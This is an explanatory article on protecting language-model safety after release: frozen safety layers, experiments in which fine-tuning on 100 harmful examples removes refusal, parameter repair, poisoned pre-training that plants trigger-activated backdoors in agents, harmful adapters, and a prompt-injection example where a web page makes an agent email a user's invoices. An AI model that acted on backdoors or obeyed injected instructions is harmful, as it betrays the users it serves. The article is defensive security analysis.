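A model's parameters often change after release. Companies fine-tune models on their own contracts, medical notes or code, and some AI developers sell this as a service. A PC's owner can install new software without changing the boot code. If developers could find the parameters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could similarly lock those and leave the rest open to training.

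### Data that determines behaviour

The software that runs a model treats the parameters as data. It reads a table of numbers from a file, multiplies it with the numbers that represent the user's text, and moves on to the next table. It would perform the same operations if the parameters were random numbers. No processor fetches a parameter as an instruction, whereas a word in the memory of the 1946 design could act as one.

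Yet the program contains almost nothing about how the model will answer. Replacing the parameter file with another of the same shape can make a cautious model reckless without changing any code.

An engineer who wants to protect a rule in an ordinary program can look for the lines of code that contain it. A parameter file has no such line telling the model to refuse to help with a poisoning. The refusal results from billions of multiplications involving many parameters, and many of those parameters also affect answers about cooking or tax.

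Safety seems to depend on some parameters more than others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing 3 per cent of a model's parameters, chosen for the purpose, made its safety collapse. Removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. But even if certain parameters are necessary for safety, keeping them unchanged may not be enough to preserve it.

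Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze safety-relevant parameters in a Llama 2 model and fine-tuned the rest on an ordinary task. They then sent the model harmful requests, some of them disguised. With nothing frozen, the model failed to refuse 54 per cent of the requests. Freezing 10 per cent of the parameters reduced this to 34 per cent, and freezing half reduced it to 18 per cent. If safety had been confined to a tenth of the parameters, freezing that tenth should have reduced the failure rate nearly as much as freezing half did.

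A hash of the whole file identifies the exact parameters but doesn't show how the model will behave. A company can refuse to run any file with a different hash, which works well for a model nobody needs to change. But fine-tuning changes the hash whether the customer taught the model contract law or bomb-making, so this check would block both.

Freezing only part of a model also requires control over the training. People who have their own copy of the parameters choose which ones to train, so they can ignore any instruction to freeze some of them. The lock can only help a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself.

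### The proposal to freeze safety layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own tables of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. The numbers that represent the text inside the model are called the hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden state and passes it to the next, and the model generates its next word from the last layer's hidden state.

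*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, published in 2025, reports that a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model is crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. The method for finding them compares how the numbers entering each layer vary, then scales the parameters of candidate layers and checks how this affects over-rejection (refusing harmless questions). In Llama-3-8B, these are layers 6 to 12.

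The proposed defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), keeps the parameters of the safety layers fixed while training adjusts all the others. In the original tests, this preserved much of the model's safety, kept its performance on the new task, and took less computation than training every layer.

In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar concentration when they scaled the layers of Llama 3 one at a time by 10 or 20 per cent. Weakening layer 13 sharply reduced refusals, and strengthening it sharply increased them. They tested only from layer 11 onwards, so they could not have identified most of the layers that SPPFT freezes, but both results point to the middle of the model.

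This is reasonable evidence that refusal depends on particular layers, but it doesn't show that freezing them protects refusal. The SPPFT tests used ordinary instructions or data with a backdoor. None of them involved someone who knew which layers were frozen and was trying to train the model to stop refusing.

### One hundred harmful examples

In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues ran that test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six models from four families, each on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then counted how often the models refused other harmful requests. With 100 examples and no parameters frozen, refusal fell from above 90 per cent to between 0 and 6 per cent.

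To find out where the damage was, they ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's hidden state with the original's, and repeated this for every new word. If the damaged model then refuses, its later layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input.

On Llama-3.1-8B, overwriting the hidden state at layer 12 produced refusal rates of only 0 to 5 per cent. At layer 15, the rates were 77 to 91 per cent. Lee and colleagues call the shallowest layer that restores at least half of the achievable refusal the transition depth, or more plainly, the recovery point. A defender who saw this result would want to protect everything up to that point.

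They therefore froze each model from layer 0 to about its recovery point and repeated the attack. For Llama, they froze layers 0 to 17, because a separate set of runs had put its recovery point at about layer 17 instead of 15. The ranges in the table cover three runs per model.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before the attack | Refusal after it, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen |
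|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing did not preserve refusal on any of the six. The attack on Llama worked as completely through the 14 unfrozen layers as through all 32.

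The results in the last two columns are better. Llama Guard, a separate model used to classify the answers, rated fewer of them unsafe when the layers were frozen. Lee and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot". With the layers frozen, 30 per cent of answers had no such opening but were still safe, up from 7 per cent. For instance, when asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama replied only that this was illegal and unethical. The near-zero refusal rates therefore overstate the damage to some models, especially OLMo-2-13B. For Llama the difference is small, since about nine answers in ten were still unsafe.

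The attack used adapters, whereas SPPFT was designed for training the original parameters directly. Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with direct training and again got refusal rates of 0 to 1 per cent. They also froze the exact layers that the SPPFT work had published for four models. Refusal rates ended between 0 and 19 per cent, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. These findings don't contradict the original results, because the training data were different, but they do mean that a provider can't rely on SPPFT against a customer who wants to remove the safeguards.

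### When freezing helped

The freeze worked when there were very few harmful examples. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful examples alone or mixed into a set for a legitimate task.

| Training data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples alone | 0–5% | 91–96% |
| 100 examples, 5 of them harmful | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 100 examples, 15 of them harmful | 0–2% | 8–14% |
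| 100 examples, 35 of them harmful | 0–2% | 0–4% |
| 100 harmful examples alone | 0% | 0–1% |

The freeze also preserved refusal when the model was trained on ten harmful examples alone, but this protection had collapsed by 25. With the mixed sets, the model learned its task nearly as well as it did without the freeze. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model was less effective, keeping refusal at only 16 to 24 per cent after training on five harmful examples alone.

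Results on other models were mixed. With 25 harmful examples, the freeze kept refusal at 95 to 98 per cent on OLMo-2-7B, but at only 21 to 52 per cent on Tulu and 33 to 60 per cent on Qwen. On Yi, freezing other layers protected refusal almost as well, so the choice of layers may not have mattered for that model.

A provider could therefore use the freeze to protect customers whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples. It is uncertain how well this would work for larger datasets. The mixed sets behaved much like purely harmful sets with the same number of harmful examples, and 5 per cent of a 100-example set is only five. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a set of 10,000 with the same share would contain 500, far more than the freeze was effective against.

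### Where the damage went

Lee and colleagues then looked for the recovery point in the models they had attacked with frozen layers. If refusal had a fixed location in the model, the recovery point should have stayed near layer 15. They moved the boundary of the frozen part of Llama upwards in stages, using 100 harmful examples each time.

| Layers frozen | Recovery point in three runs |
|---|---|
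| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 15, 18, 18 |
| 0–17 | 27, 27, 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

As long as training could change the layers around layer 15, the damage stayed there. Once the frozen part covered those layers, the recovery point moved to about ten layers above the boundary, close to the output. In the other five models, the recovery point shifted less, ending two to nine layers above the boundary.

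A check in the opposite direction also showed that the damage in Llama was now in the late layers. Lee and colleagues copied the hidden state of the model attacked with frozen layers into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this cut the refusal rate from above 90 per cent to zero, while copying from a model with harmless fine-tuning left it at 70 to 85 per cent.

The recovery point therefore shows only where one particular attack eliminated refusal, and another attack could eliminate it elsewhere. The unrestricted attack also changed Llama's upper layers, but those changes alone were not enough to eliminate refusal. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the upper layers in ways that did eliminate it.

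### A model with two parameters

The same thing happens in a model small enough to follow by hand. Suppose it refuses a harmful request if w₁ + w₂ > 0 and otherwise complies. Safety training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model refuses. Someone who studies this model will find that refusal depends entirely on w₁, because setting w₁ to zero makes the model comply, while w₂ is already zero.

Now suppose each step of harmful training lowers every unfrozen parameter by 0.5. If no parameters are frozen, one step gives 0.5 + (−0.5) = 0, and the model complies.

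With w₁ frozen at 1, the first step brings w₂ to −0.5. The sum is 0.5, so the model still refuses. After the second step the sum is 0 and the model complies. After four steps w₂ is −2 and the sum is −1, well below the point where the model stops refusing. w₁ is still exactly 1, so its hash would match the original.

Freezing w₁ doubled the number of steps but did not prevent the result. This fits the experiment, where the freeze held against five examples but failed against 25. The free parameter also had to move further. Similarly, in Llama, as the frozen part grew, the average change in each table that training could still alter rose to 1.57 times the change in the unrestricted attack.

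Lee and colleagues tried a stricter freeze that left only the last layer open. Refusal still fell to 13 per cent or less on Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. It stayed at 66 to 73 per cent on OLMo-2-7B and at 90 to 96 per cent on OLMo-2-13B, which gave no unsafe answers in any run. The strict freeze therefore works for the two OLMo models, at least against this attack, but customers may not be able to teach a model much through one layer. Freezing only the middle and upper layers protects none of the six models. An attack through the bottom four layers alone cut refusal to 32 per cent or less on all of them, and at least half the answers were unsafe.

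### Why boot code can do what frozen layers can't

A boot ROM protects the software that loads after it because it runs first and won't start a loader with a wrong signature. Frozen lower layers also run before the layers that training can change, but they pass on a hidden state without checking those layers. The later layers then determine the answer. A signature check on the later layers wouldn't help, because fine-tuning is supposed to change them and nobody knows their correct values in advance.

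A provider might try to build the missing check outside the model. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original models' hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. When comparing a harmful request with a harmless one, the classifier rated the harmful one as more likely to be harmful in 75 to 99.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model and layer. So the damaged models still represented the difference between the two.

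That is weaker evidence of surviving safety than it seems, because models that had never had safety training separated the same requests almost as well. The classifier was also unreliable as a filter for harmful requests. The attack had shifted all its scores, so the old cut-off between harmful and harmless no longer worked. Resetting the cut-off raised its accuracy on new requests to Llama from 60 to 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

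### Removing the damage afterwards

If a lock fails, a provider can try recovery. The simplest method is to discard the customer's training and restore the signed original, as a PC maker restores clean firmware from a second copy. Lee and colleagues tested a method that keeps more of the training.

Subtracting a model's original parameters from its fine-tuned ones gives a table of changes for each table of parameters. Each table of changes can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Removing the two strongest patterns restored the refusal rate to between 76 and 100 per cent on four models. Removing two patterns chosen at random never raised it above 26 per cent.

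How well the repair worked depended on how the attacker had trained the model. When the attacker used adapters on only some of Llama's tables and made three passes through the data, removing two patterns recovered 99 per cent of the original refusal. With adapters on more tables, recovery fell to 74 per cent, and with eight passes as well, it fell to 35 per cent. An attacker who knew about the repair could prevent any recovery by spreading the changes evenly over many patterns.

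A provider would at least want to know when the repair has failed. Lee and colleagues used 75 harmless fine-tunings of Llama to build a detector that measured how evenly changes were spread across the parameters. It recognised the attacks that spread their changes, but flagged only three of 14 failed repairs. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunings with no attempt at concealment. Testing the repaired model's answers would be safer than trusting a measurement of its parameters.

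### Harmless training also erodes safety

Fine-tuning could make a model less safe even if the provider screened out every harmful example, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of successful attacks on a model from almost zero to 85.7 per cent. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent after such training.

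Researchers have offered several explanations, and which one is right matters for what a provider should protect.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute the damage to conflicting gradients, meaning that a training step that improves the customer's task may also make the model less safe. If so, removing the conflicting examples or correcting the conflicting steps should solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tested this with three sets of harmless examples, chosen for strong conflict, for weak conflict and at random. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree, so conflict can cause the damage but isn't required for it.

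Guo and colleagues' own explanation is about how the model gets from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They measured how sharply the model's refusals react to small changes in each group of parameters. Safety training had made this sensitivity about a hundred times smaller across most of the model. Training on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one table of the last layer, while training on the science questions raised it there by a factor of only 1.2.

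They also measured which words the model favoured at each layer. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still grew in the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. The model had not lost its ability to refuse, which would explain why the damage is easy to reverse. A few safety examples restored refusal, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without any training.

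Springer and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation. They argue that training on an unrelated task may start at right angles to the few directions that matter for safety, as one would expect in a model with billions of parameters, but doesn't stay that way. The slope changes as the parameters move, and this curvature can gradually bend the path towards those directions.

Let t be the amount of training. Under their assumptions, the movement along the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², early in training. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so

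loss of safety ∝ (t²)² = t⁴

If the loss follows this curve, doubling the training multiplies it by at least 16, and ten times as much training multiplies it by 10,000. Safety can therefore look stable in an early check and collapse soon afterwards. The theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the curvature links the new task to the sensitive directions. It also assumes that the starting model meets its safety goals perfectly, although Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough. It gives a growth rate but doesn't predict how many training steps it takes before a real model stops refusing harmful requests.

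In both explanations, safety depends on relatively few directions, but the explanations differ on the model's state before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues treat safety as sharply curved from the start, while Guo and colleagues measured a mostly flat model that sharpened near the output during training. Either account poses a problem for a fixed lock. If the training path bends, directions that looked irrelevant at the beginning may become relevant later. If the weak point is near the output, SPPFT doesn't protect it because it freezes the middle layers. Freezing the upper layers instead doesn't always work. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 14 to 31 of Llama, training on 100 harmful examples still removed refusal by changing the layers below.

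The choice of harmless data makes a big difference, even though conflict between slopes is not the whole cause. Li and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, by whether their hidden states resembled those of harmful answers or of refusals. Before fine-tuning, 3.5 per cent of attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded in one test. The figure was 18.5 per cent after training on 1,000 random examples, 39 per cent after training on the 1,000 most like harmful answers, and zero after training on the 1,000 most like refusals.

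Filtering out the risky examples helped less in a different test than these extremes suggest. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.5 to about 10 per cent after training on code, but made no difference after training on mathematics.

### Locking a combination of parameters

In the two-parameter model, freezing w₁ failed because refusal depends on the sum of the parameters, so a better lock would freeze the sum. Let s = w₁ + w₂ and d = w₁ − w₂, and allow training to change only d. With s fixed at 1, training can raise w₁ to 3, but w₂ must then fall to −2. The model still refuses, even though both original parameters have changed.

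Kim and colleagues do something similar in real models with a method called WSR-Tune. They record the hidden states that harmful requests and safe refusals produce in each layer, and find the main directions in which those states vary. They then rewrite the layer's parameters in terms of these directions, freeze the combinations that matter most for refusals, and train the rest.

With 10 per cent of the combinations frozen, 15 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 34 per cent when 10 per cent of the original parameters were frozen and 18 per cent when half were. The advantage was smaller on a chat version of Llama 2, where 7 per cent of attacks succeeded with WSR-Tune and 9 per cent with a well-chosen freeze of the original parameters. The WSR-Tune model was slightly less accurate on the customer's mathematics task.

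Many methods improve safety but lose much more task accuracy. In the same comparison, AsFT kept successful attacks to 5 per cent, but its mathematics accuracy was 20 per cent, compared with 39 for WSR-Tune and 41 for ordinary fine-tuning. SN-Tune, which freezes individual safety neurons, did worse than no protection, with 27 per cent of attacks succeeding instead of 21. Kim and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, which may account for part of these gaps.

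WSR-Tune looks like a useful protection against accidental erosion, but Kim and colleagues tested it only on ordinary tasks, not against deliberate attempts to remove refusal with harmful examples. The toy model makes the lock look stronger than it is, because its refusal depends on a single known sum. In a real model, the combinations come from a sample of harmful requests, and training might remove refusal in a way the sample didn't reveal, as it did when layers were frozen.

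### Safety training that is harder to undo

Developers can also change the safety training itself, rather than lock parameters afterwards. The aim is a model whose safeguards take much more fine-tuning to remove. In the two-parameter model, this would mean finishing safety training with w₂ at 20 instead of 0. An attacker who can change only w₂ would then need 42 steps instead of 2.

Lee and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. Representation Noising removes the model's internal representations of harmful material from all layers, leaving less for an attacker to restore. Booster adds a term to safety training that limits the effect of harmful changes to the parameters. TAR is designed to produce safeguards that survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

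Resisting hundreds of training steps would be a real improvement, since the standard attack by Lee and colleagues took only 75 (100 examples in batches of four, repeated three times). These methods are the only ones discussed so far that could protect a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the protection is in the parameters and doesn't depend on who runs the training. They also address the weakness that Guo and colleagues found in ordinary safety training, which leaves the harmful material in place and changes only what the model does with it.

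The October experiment did not test any of them, so its results are not evidence that they fail. But each further training step may bring an attacker closer to removing such a safeguard, whereas a write-protected chip blocks the thousandth attempt just as it blocked the first. Yi and colleagues found that existing defences for fine-tuning services weaken sharply as the share of harmful data rises. A developer who claims that a safeguard is hard to remove should therefore say how many examples and steps it withstood, and whether the attacker knew how it worked.

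For a fine-tuning service, the dependable time to lock the parameters is after training. The provider can run its safety tests on each customer's finished model and sign the whole parameter file only if the model passes. If harmless training caused the failure, adding a few safety examples may be enough to repair the model, and the provider can then test it again.

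## What can still change a model's behaviour when its configuration and parameters are fixed?

Signing a finished parameter file lets an operator detect changes to it, but the model still runs from memory that software can write to. A stricter lock would be to build the parameters into the chip, as one company has done and as computer makers once did with boot code in mask ROM.

### A language model in mask ROM

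In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas presented the HC1, a chip that runs a single language model, Llama 3.1 8B. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, the chip stores the model's 8 billion parameters in mask ROM, and the same circuits do the multiplying, so it never has to fetch a parameter from elsewhere. Adapters and the key-value cache are held in SRAM, a fast rewritable memory. The cache keeps intermediate results from the conversation so far, so the chip doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word.

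An ordinary AI chip loads parameters from a file and can load different ones a minute later. Taalas's HC1 chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. To install another model, Taalas changes two metal layers in the chip's design and has new chips manufactured. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this takes two months from the day Taalas receives a model it has never seen before.

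Taalas built the chip for speed and low cost. Bajic says slow answers and high prices are the two barriers to wider use of AI, and gives the HC1's speed as 17,000 tokens per second per user. In the public demonstration, heise online got almost 16,000, compared with around 230 for an Nvidia H200 running the same model. AMD (2026) also cited performance and efficiency when it announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy Taalas. 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed the purchase on November 17. The price was about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions.

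Although safety was not the aim, the lock on the parameters is very strong. There is no register bit for malicious software to clear, and the protection remains after a reset. All 32 layers stay fixed, whereas the layer-freezing experiments left some trainable.

However, the chip doesn't contain Meta's exact parameters. Taalas rounded each one to 3 or 6 bits to make them fit. A 3-bit number can take only eight values, and Bajic acknowledges that the rounding reduces quality somewhat. Safety tests of Meta's original file therefore don't establish how the chip will behave, so the developer has to test the rounded version before manufacture. A flaw discovered later stays in every chip already made, as with the flaws in Apple's boot ROM.

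Replacing the chips is slow, but it may be affordable for a large developer. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having customised chips made in reasonable volumes. He expected each next-generation chip to hold 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 50 chips.

Even with the configuration and parameters fixed, an attacker could poison the training data before manufacture, load a harmful adapter afterwards, or give the model misleading text while it is in use.

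### Poisoned data before the lock

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the 250-document result mentioned earlier. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. The 250 documents were about equally effective at planting a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The study was designed to test an assumption behind earlier research, which measured poisoning as a share of the training data. That measure made large models seem safer, because an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share of a larger dataset.

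The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share as 0.00016 per cent. In the largest dataset that is about 416,000 tokens, or roughly 1,700 per document. The same documents would make up 0.007 per cent of the smallest dataset. The effect was similar despite this more than 40-fold difference, so the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

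Anthropic, which ran the experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes. It doesn't follow that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code or serve a foreign state. The largest model tested was also small compared with those of leading AI companies.

There is now evidence for more harmful backdoors, at least in small models. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents using only clean data (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). The backdoor survived this training, and the agents took a harmful action when the trigger appeared. Larger models did so more often.

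Hu and colleagues used much more poisoned data in their main tests, up to a thousandth of the data, or about 100 million tokens. They still found a weaker effect at far smaller shares. Their main measure also favours the attacker, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the harmful action.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on tests of general ability, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model of the same size. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never took the harmful action. A developer who relied on such tests could approve a poisoned model and have it built into chips.

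Clean training can sometimes disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted backdoors during fine-tuning, then applied clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, a scoring model rated answers to prompts with the backdoor's trigger much like answers to prompts without it.

Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor survived almost unchanged. One likely reason is that their pre-training attack taught an action that would rarely appear in such data. The fine-tuning attack corrupted examples of refusal, a behaviour that preference training on harmless answers teaches again. The stage at which the training data was poisoned may also matter.

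Locking a poisoned dataset preserves the poisoned documents and can delay the repair. If an engineer deletes them, the dataset's hash changes, and the launcher will reject the cleaned copy until the signers approve a new manifest.

A calculation shows how little it helps to read samples before signing. Suppose 250 of a dataset's 200 million documents are poisoned. If the signers read 10,000 documents chosen at random, the probability of seeing at least one of the 250 is

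1 − (1 − 250/200,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 per cent.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, security tools can flag altered code, but poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model because training blends its effect with that of every other document. They therefore treat data auditing as a separate defence, which includes filtering for poisoned content and recording where each document came from.

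*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training data into a benign form. Unlike hashing, rewriting changes the content, so it could weaken poison that nobody has identified. The developer has to filter and rewrite the data before hashing it.

### Adapters after the lock

The HC1's owner can't retrain the parameters in its mask ROM but can load an adapter, which Bajic presents as flexibility the chip retains. In the one-parameter model, w stays fixed at 3, but setting the adapter's number a to −3 makes the output zero for every input.

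Real adapters have less freedom, because they contain far fewer numbers than the tables they adjust. But removing refusal may not take much freedom. When Lee and colleagues used adapters to remove refusal, two patterns of change accounted for much of the damage to four of their models.

One of the models they attacked was Llama-3.1-8B, the model on the HC1. A harmful adapter would probably also work on the chip if it fits in the available memory and the attacker trains it to suit the rounded parameters. The attack would leave every parameter in the ROM unchanged.

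The commentator falkai argues in *AI baked into silicon* that tampering with the adapter memory would be harder than fine-tuning a downloaded model, but possible for an attacker with enough resources. Chips also can't be copied like files, so each person who wants to misuse one has to obtain it physically. Physical tampering matters most for chips in consumer devices, because the owner has the hardware. Taalas intends its chips for data centres, where it matters more who has permission to load adapters.

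Adapter memory is also useful for repairs. falkai warns that a manufacturer can't send out an update for a flawed model in silicon. The ROM can't be changed, but an operator could load an adapter trained to correct the flaw. Clearing the adapter from memory would bring back the original behaviour.

A chip maker could borrow from verified boot to allow repairs while blocking unauthorised adapters. The chip would hold a public key in ROM and refuse any adapter without a valid signature. Before signing an adapter, the developer would test it together with the parameters it modifies.

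The signature should also cover the combination of adapters in use, because adapters that pass a test separately can fail it together. Suppose a small model refuses a harmful request when w + a > 0, where w is fixed at 1 and a is the sum of the adapters' values. An adapter with a value of −0.6 leaves a total of 0.4, so the model still refuses and passes the test. A second adapter with the same value also passes on its own. If the chip lets a user load both, the total is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model complies even though each adapter's signature is valid.

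### Text the model reads during use

A chip with no adapter memory would still need memory for the conversation. A model's context is the text it can take in at one time, including the company's system prompt, the user's messages and anything the model's tools have fetched. The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt altered the model's behaviour through its context, without changing its parameters.

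In the 1946 design, instructions and data shared one memory, but a word acted as an instruction only when the control unit fetched it as one. A language model has no such step. It receives the system prompt, the request and any web page as one sequence of tokens, and processes them all with the same parameters. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority, but this is a learned tendency that no circuit enforces.

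Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and the page contains a sentence that says to email the user's latest invoices to an address. The user regards the whole page as data, but if the model treats that sentence as an instruction, the agent sends the invoices even though every hash and signature still matches. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The context can also activate a backdoor from training. Hu and colleagues found that the trigger can be ordinary text that appears in legitimate work, so the attacker doesn't need to send anything to the finished agent.

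Lin and colleagues mention L2MAC, a system whose designers describe a language model as a stored-program computer. A computer's working memory can't be entirely read-only either, so operating systems limit what each program may do. Lin and colleagues similarly propose that the model generate text while conventional software with fixed rules controls what happens next. In the invoice example, that software could let the agent read web pages but require the user's approval before it sends an email. This would stop the theft even if the injected sentence had misled the model, but it would not correct a false statement in the summary.

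The context is much easier to clean than the parameters. Clearing the key-value cache removes the conversation from the HC1, much as a restart clears a PC's working memory. But many agents save notes to files and read them in later sessions. An instruction injected into those notes survives the clearing, as malicious software on a disk survives a restart.

### The secure weight module

There is little reason to keep the HC1's parameters secret, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. Companies that don't publish their parameters want protection from theft as well as from changes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed device for this purpose, the secure weight module. It would store a model's parameters and do all the calculations with them inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Software outside the enclosure could send only a few kinds of command,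 such as a request to run the model on some text.

Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, already shield parameters during use. But Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced of these systems depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them might get the parameters. The module would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, so an attacker would have much less to exploit.

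The module would store the parameters in a memory that can be written only once. This resembles programmable ROM more than the HC1's mask ROM, because the manufacturer could make identical modules and developers could load different models into them. A separate memory would hold the inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and fixed connections would keep parameters from leaking into it. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip performed an invalid operation. The developer could use attestation to check that a module is genuine before loading any parameters.

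The module would make it much harder to steal a model and fine-tune away its safeguards, and it would stop an administrator from altering the parameters after loading. But it would run a poisoned model as reliably as a clean one, and it would still have to accept text from outside. Whether somebody could load an adapter depends on which commands the module's designers allow, and Gekker and colleagues mention running the model "and potentially other functions".

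Secrecy would also have limits, because an attacker who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem and suggest returning less detailed outputs, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

Nobody has built a complete module yet. Existing tamper-resistant devices protect cryptographic keys with fairly simple circuits, but this one would have to enclose something close to a full graphics processor. Gekker and colleagues report estimates that developing enclosures that resist state attackers would take 18 months to four years, and they consider the finished module "likely several years away from production readiness". They would like it to slow a model by less than 10 per cent. They also expect its firmware to need updates, so it would need the same protections against forged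 and outdated firmware as other computers.

### What each lock covers

In the table, "yes" means that the lock blocks or reveals a later change, not that the original contents were safe. The last row concerns permissions that conventional software enforces on an agent.

| Lock | Configuration | Data list | Parameters | Adapters | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest and launcher | Yes | Yes, including any poisoned documents | Only through signed checkpoints | Only during training, if the manifest covers them | No |
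| Signature on the released parameter file | No | No | Yes, if the operator checks it | No | No |
| Mask ROM, as in the HC1 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Secure weight module (proposed) | No | No | Yes, and it also hinders theft | Depends on the commands it accepts | No |
| Signature check on adapters | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Permissions outside the model | No | No | No | No | No, but they limit what an agent can do after reading it |
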